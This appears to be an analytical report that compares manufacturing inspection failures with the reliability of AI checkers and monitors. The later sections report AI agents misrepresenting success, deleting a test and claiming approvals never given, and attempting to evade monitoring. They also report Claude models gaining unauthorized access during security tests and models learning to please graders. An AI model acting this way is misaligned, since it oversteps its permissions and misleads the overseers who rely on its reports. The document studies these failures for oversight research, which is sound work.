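ARC disputes NHTSA's conclusion. It called the seven US ruptures random "one-off" anomalies and, in its reply to the agency, described the blocked openings as hypothesized. NHTSA paused the recall effort in December 2024 to investigate further (Fortune, 2024).

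Between August 2017 and June 2018, ARC added automated borescopes, optical instruments that look inside the inflator for debris. According to IBJ's *Regulators stand by decision that 50M air bag inflators are dangerous*, NHTSA knew of no ruptures on the road among the inflators inspected this way. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the inspections work. Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators is about one in 7.3 million. At that rate, ten million more inflators would have a 25% chance of no ruptures, and the chance would be higher in practice because newer cars have had less time to crash. The borescopes also would not necessarily detect a weak weld.

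### Battery cells in the Chevrolet Bolt

General Motors (GM) recalled the Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car, because its batteries could catch fire. GM's *General Motors to Recall Additional Bolt EVs* (2021) identifies the root cause as two rare manufacturing defects, a torn anode tab and a folded separator, in the same battery cell. GM's supplier LG made the cells. GM's filings do not describe LG's factory inspection, so they cannot show that it passed the defective cells.

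GM's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* (2021) describes an inspection of electric car batteries that probably missed a defect. In late April 2021, dealers began running diagnostics, without cameras, to find and replace defective modules. They also installed software to warn owners of later problems. On 2 July, GM learned from a media report of a fire in a car that had been through this process, and on 13 July it learned of a second. An examination found that the battery was the likely source of the first fire. The second car was not available to examine, so the cause of that fire is unknown. GM has not disclosed whether the dealer had kept or replaced the original module in the first car. If the dealer had replaced it, the diagnostics may have worked and the new module may have failed.

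The failure took about two months to show. GM decided on 17 July to recall the same cars again, and on 21 July GM and LG identified the two defects. LG then took apart used and new cells, including some from other factories, and found that both defects could occur in cars outside the recall, so GM extended the recall to newer models in August.

GM estimated that 1% of the 50,413 cars in the July filing were defective, as were 1% of the 52,417 in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-650* (2023). Adient could identify individual suspect units from its recorded angles, whereas GM first had to rely on production dates and battery types. For cars whose packs it did not replace, GM's final remedy was again diagnostic software that monitors the battery as the owner drives.

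### Ignored and loosened limits

In 2016, the FDA inspected a Kansas plant where Hospira, a Pfizer subsidiary, made injectable medicines. According to *FDA Warning Letter*, a summary of the letter the agency sent in February 2017, a customer had complained about particles in one batch. Hospira found pieces of cardboard in samples it had kept from that batch and blamed the handling of vial stoppers. It did not recall the batch until four months after the complaint, and a later check found contamination in 190 of the stored samples.

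Hospira had no alert or action limits for its semi-automatic and fully automatic inspection, so a rise in rejected vials would not have triggered an investigation. Its procedures also told operators to ignore defect limits after changes to the inspection process, which is when a machine most needs checking. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the FDA said the missing limits "may have resulted in the release of products". It is unclear from either account whether a machine or a person let the cardboard through.

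More recently, the drug maker Amneal raised the share of defective bags it would tolerate in a lot so that plastic infusion bags containing fibres would pass. RAPS reports that the FDA called this unacceptable. *Warning Letter due to Particles in Infusion Bags*, which appears to describe the same case without naming the company, adds that the company acted only after FDA inspectors had found the problems. The company alerted the FDA on 26 March 2025 and recalled two batches of an anaesthetic on 18 April. The FDA judged its proposed new limits still inadequate. It is unclear from these accounts whether people or machines inspected the bags, but a camera would not have helped, because the lots passed under a limit that allowed too many defects.

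Human inspectors also miss defects. *FDA criticizes Manual Visual Inspection* describes a visit to a company where a randomly selected inspector did not reach the company's required detection rates for critical defects. The company had also downgraded one type of particle from "critical" to "major" without scientific justification.

Staff can sometimes switch off an automatic check. Dechert (2016), a law firm's report on the airbag maker Takata, describes a press for airbag propellant wafers that monitored the force on each wafer and automatically rejected any it had pressed too lightly. Takata introduced this feature in September 2001, and until September 2002 an engineer could turn it off by hand. The report's description of the press does not establish that anyone shipped under-pressed wafers as a result.

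### The BowTie study at Los Alamos

Published reports on deployed systems rarely give figures for both testing and use. Bosch's injector needle results come from a test on 380 needles. Parts inspected with ARC's borescopes have a record on the road, but there is no published detection rate for the borescopes. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which makes specialized parts in small numbers for US national security work, tested detectors on real parts and then built a tool for inspectors.

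*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George et al., 2026) uses BowTie, a dataset of 1,360 images of reflective metal parts from ten trays. Inspectors check the parts for gouges, nicks, chips, voids and inclusions (foreign particles). The researchers sorted nine trays into three groups by colour. They excluded the tenth because its colour and zoom did not match the others, although a working inspection system would have had to handle it. That tray had 25 defective images out of 136 (18%), compared with 8% in the rest.

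One study trained 19 one-class detectors. For each colour group, it chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on one set of images, then tested the detector on another set. EfficientAD did best on the first two groups and PatchCore on the third. The number of images each detector classified correctly can be calculated from the published scores and test set sizes.

| Detector | Group 1: defective caught (of 17) | Group 1: good rejected (of 38) | Group 2: defective caught (of 10) | Group 2: good rejected (of 39) | Group 3: defective caught (of 21) | Group 3: good rejected (of 37) |
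|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 14 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| PatchCore | 14 | 6 | 9 | 23 | 18 | 7 |
| Dinomaly | 16 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| CFlow | 12 | 1 | 10 | 39 | 18 | 13 |

CFlow, which estimates how likely an image's features are among good parts, falsely rejected only one image in the first group but rejected every image in the second. Over all three groups, PatchCore caught 85% of the defective images and rejected 32% of the good ones. Those rates are close to the 85% and 35% that See measured for human inspectors at Sandia, although the parts and defects were different. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few defective images that one more miss in the second group would lower the detection rate by ten percentage points.

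Preparing the images differently changed the results as much as changing the detector. Using images 448 pixels wide instead of 256 raised PatchCore's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for good and defective images, by 0.27 in the second group and by about 0.05 in the other two. Converting the images to greyscale raised CFlow's macro F1 by 0.56 in the second group and lowered it by 0.44 in the first.

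Szklarzewski and colleagues suspected that some of the training images labeled "good" were not good. They ran all 19 detectors on their own training images and marked the images that at least six detectors flagged as abnormal. When they removed these images and retrained the detectors, PatchCore's macro F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in the second group but fell from 0.82 to 0.72 in the third. DRAEM's score in the third group fell by nearly half. Some of the removed images may have shown rare but good parts. The researchers recommend that experts review the flagged images instead of deleting them all.

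One inspection tool replaces a workflow in which inspectors looked at each image in a viewer and typed their decisions into a spreadsheet. It displays a heatmap of suspicious areas and uses a second model to outline each one. Inspectors accept, reject or adjust the outlines and make the final decision on the part. The tool stores these decisions for retraining and lets trainees compare their judgements with those of experts. When the paper describing it appeared, inspectors had begun initial operational testing, but nobody had yet measured whether the tool made them faster or more consistent.

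BowTie also lacked exact defect outlines, so the researchers demonstrated the tool's measurements on a metal nut from MVTec AD. PatchCore had a pixel-level AUROC of 98.9% on this product, but the area it marked on the nut overlapped the true defect by only 67%. An inspector deciding whether a scratch exceeds a size limit would still need to correct the outline.

### Failure mechanisms by case

| Case | Type of inspection | Why it failed | How the failure came to light | Time taken |
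|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla labels | Camera | Tool worked inconsistently, for unknown reasons | Internal audit | 17 months from first affected car |
| Adient recliners | Position sensor | Sensor could not detect a tilted segment, which fell out after the check | Not published | Not published |
| ARC inflators | Test firing of a sample | Most inflators went untested, and defects were rare | Ruptures in crashes | About seven years for the 2002 Chrysler |
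| BMW's 36 cars | Test firing of a sample | ARC shipped part of a rejected lot | BMW learned that the quarantine had failed | Not published |
| Chevrolet Bolt | Dealers' battery diagnostics | Diagnostics probably missed a defective module | Fire after the repair | About two months |
| Hospira vials | Visual, partly or fully automatic | No alert limits, and staff ignored defect limits after process changes | Customer complaint | Recall four months after the complaint |
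| Infusion bags | Visual, by people or machines | Company raised its limit for defective bags | FDA inspection | Recall 23 days after the company alerted the FDA |
| BowTie parts (test only) | Camera with one-class detectors | Appearance varied between trays, and some training images may have been mislabelled | Benchmark on labelled images | – |

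## What inspection shows about AI systems that check other work

AI models now review computer code, grade other models' answers and watch for misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors have become the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models. Much like an inspection station, an AI checker accepts or rejects each piece of work and can do either wrongly, and people rarely look at what it accepts.

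### Checks that fail together

Factories and AI developers both put several checks in a row, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of two inspection stations misses 5% of defective parts. If the misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of defective parts get past both stations. But if half of each station's misses have a common cause, such as a reflection that hides the same cracks from both cameras, both stations miss those 2.5% of defective parts. They also both miss another 0.06% by chance, so about 2.6% get through.

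| Stations in a row | Defects missed, independent stations | Defects missed, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.56% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.50% |

A third station of the same kind would catch almost no additional defects here. A less accurate station that works differently would help more. For example, an ultrasonic test that missed 20% of defects, independently of the camera, would leave only 1% undetected.

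Testing each station separately does not reveal the shared cause of their misses. A factory can show that a station detects at least 95% of defects, with 95% confidence, by running 59 defective parts through it without a miss. Passing this test at two stations does not justify multiplying the 5% miss rates to claim that only 0.25% of defects escape both, because both stations may miss the same parts. To demonstrate that figure directly with the same confidence, the factory would have to run 1,197 defective parts through both stations and find that none escaped both.

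Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

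Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on each of two tests, eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those tests too.

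In the published counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 tests in a million. In a random group of three, at least two programs would fail together on about 37, compared with about one if failures were independent. Voting would therefore have greatly reduced failures, though by a much smaller factor than the theory predicts. Comparing voting with the average program also overstates its benefit, because one bad program caused half of all the failures and the median program failed only 97 times.

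About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when the computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

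The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made faults that others shared. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused these critics of inaccuracies. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, because too many tests would be necessary, as with the 1,197 parts.

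### Correlated errors among language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. The extra versions only help if the models that write or check them make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

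Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even across companies and designs. A developer who picks the two most accurate models available as independent checkers may therefore get two that are unusually likely to make the same mistakes. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong. The questions were also multiple-choice and the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models reviewing code.

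Kim and colleagues then had one model judge the others' answers without the answer key. The judge counts a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose a model gets 300 questions wrong, and the judge is also wrong on 150 of them. If they gave the same wrong answer on a third of those 150, as they would by chance, the judge would accept 50 wrong answers and catch 83% of the errors. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60%, it would accept 90 and catch 70%. In the experiment, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

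Goel and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and includes the probability a model assigns to each answer. They found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Tests of a model can overlap too. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how readily a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. A developer that runs all eight benchmarks may have closer to three separate checks than eight. About ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the score on several benchmarks.

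### TASTE and the need to test the checker

An AI checker, like an inspection station, needs to be tested on the task it will do, even if the same model does well on other tasks. A benchmark for judging research shows why.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. A model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

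Expert labels were unreliable at first. Before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed only 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better. Counting only strongly confident preferences after discussion raised agreement to 68%. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and other researchers matched its labels an estimated 77% of the time. A second method gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs.

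The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. This is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have matched at least 55 of the 92 labels, or 60%, about half the time. Fable 5's score may not be pure luck, since it rose from 48% to 60% when the model reasoned more, and by a similar amount in a second version of the test. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce. They included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

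The average also hid a weakness on pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score implies that it matched only about a quarter on the other 18. Researchers matched 83% of the labels on 19 such pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on the 18 pairs by 17 points. The exact figures are uncertain with so few pairs, but a developer who looked only at the average would not have known what to fix.

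Another test reversed the order of the two proposals. This changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, much as a part might pass or fail inspection depending on its orientation on the conveyor. Averaging the two orders removes the direct effect of position, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst.

One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time. Researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores. *TASTE* also has no equivalent of a factory's microscope, because its labels are opinions and nobody carried out the proposals to find out which ones worked.

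Models do much better at research when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models plan experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks tested different skills and largely different models, so they cannot show that the lack of a score explains the whole gap. But they suggest that a model's success as a researcher is poor evidence of how well it judges other people's research.

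### Few alarms from an untested monitor

When an AI monitor raises few alarms, its developer can't tell from that alone whether there are few problems or the monitor is missing them. A factory has the same difficulty when its inspection system rejects few parts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect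 a higher risk.

A factory with poor inspection can still ship few defective parts if it makes few. If the process gets worse, more defects will get through. More capable AI models could raise the risk in the same way, even if the monitoring stayed the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They expect different terms for future reviews. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly an independent check because Claude is the model family being assessed.

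Work can also bypass the check. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. It had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts and missed a set. Anthropic noticed the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

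Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Those four incidents worked like challenge parts. By the formula for tests without a miss, finding four out of four shows only that the detection rate is at least 47%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to similar incidents, and all four came from tests by the same outside supplier. An incident that left no sign for the first stage to notice would never have reached Claude.

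monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test such claims separately. One claim is coverage, meaning that monitors are in place wherever the company uses agents internally. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue agent if there were one. Anthropic's first scan failed on coverage, while the second left the detection rate largely unknown.

### Training against the check

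Unlike a casting, an AI model can learn to pass inspection, because it changes during training and developers often reward it for work that a checker accepts. People can defeat a check on a manufactured part, as the operators at the electronics plant did by retesting failed components, but the part's defects stay the same.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, 200 of which it cannot do. At first it visibly fails 180 of them and gives wrong answers that look right on the other 20, so the checker catches 90% of the bad work. After training that rewards only accepted answers, the model produces 180 convincing wrong answers and 20 visible failures, and the same checker catches 10%. Rejections fall from 180 to 20, which looks like progress, and the checker would still catch 90% of the bad work in a test set from before training.

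In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for evidence that training makes models try to please the grader. This is hard to tell from behaviour alone, because a model that adopts a code style after learning that its grader prefers it might be trying to please the grader or might assume that users like that style too. The researchers therefore trained models on artificial documents to make them believe that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another.

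They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. The result comes from a single run and depends on the artificial documents changing the models' beliefs as intended. It does not show that the models hid faults, but a model that puts the grader's wishes above the user's has a reason to hide them when those wishes conflict.

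AI agents can also tamper with the checks on their work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In about 2% of them the agent severely misrepresented its success, and a similar share contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted a test it could not convert and reported the job complete. Others claimed approval from review agents that had not given it. Developers can prevent some of this by keeping the tests and approval records where the agent cannot edit them.

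Secret test cases are also less dependable for AI systems. A cracked part has the same crack whether or not it is being used as a test, but a model may behave better if it recognizes a test. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations and acknowledges that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses the problem, and combines fixed tests with monitoring and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

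### Cheap repetition and proof

Other differences favour AI checkers. Testing an airbag inflator destroys it, but a program can be tested repeatedly. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests corresponded to about twenty years of use, and each program needed only several hundred hours of computer time in 1984. Developers can also keep complete records and search them again when they learn of a new kind of failure, as Anthropic did, whereas some manufacturers keep no production images. However, repeated testing finds only the failures that the test can detect, and Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment needed a trusted reference program to decide which answers were wrong.

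Engineers can sometimes prove that a program is correct instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. They write an exact specification and a proof that the program meets it for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether the author wanted it to pass. A factory can't do this for castings, because a proof applies to a design and each casting can have its own flaws.

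In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a proof would have exposed the mistake of the students who forgot that a 180-degree angle makes a straight line, because a valid proof would have to cover that case. The mistake of comparing cosines could have survived a proof that treated numbers as exact, because the comparison is correct in exact arithmetic. To catch it, an engineer would have had to include the computer's rounding in the specification.

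Much of the work that AI models now check has no such specification. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a research proposal worth pursuing, for example, so developers still need people to label a test set for a model that checks proposals.
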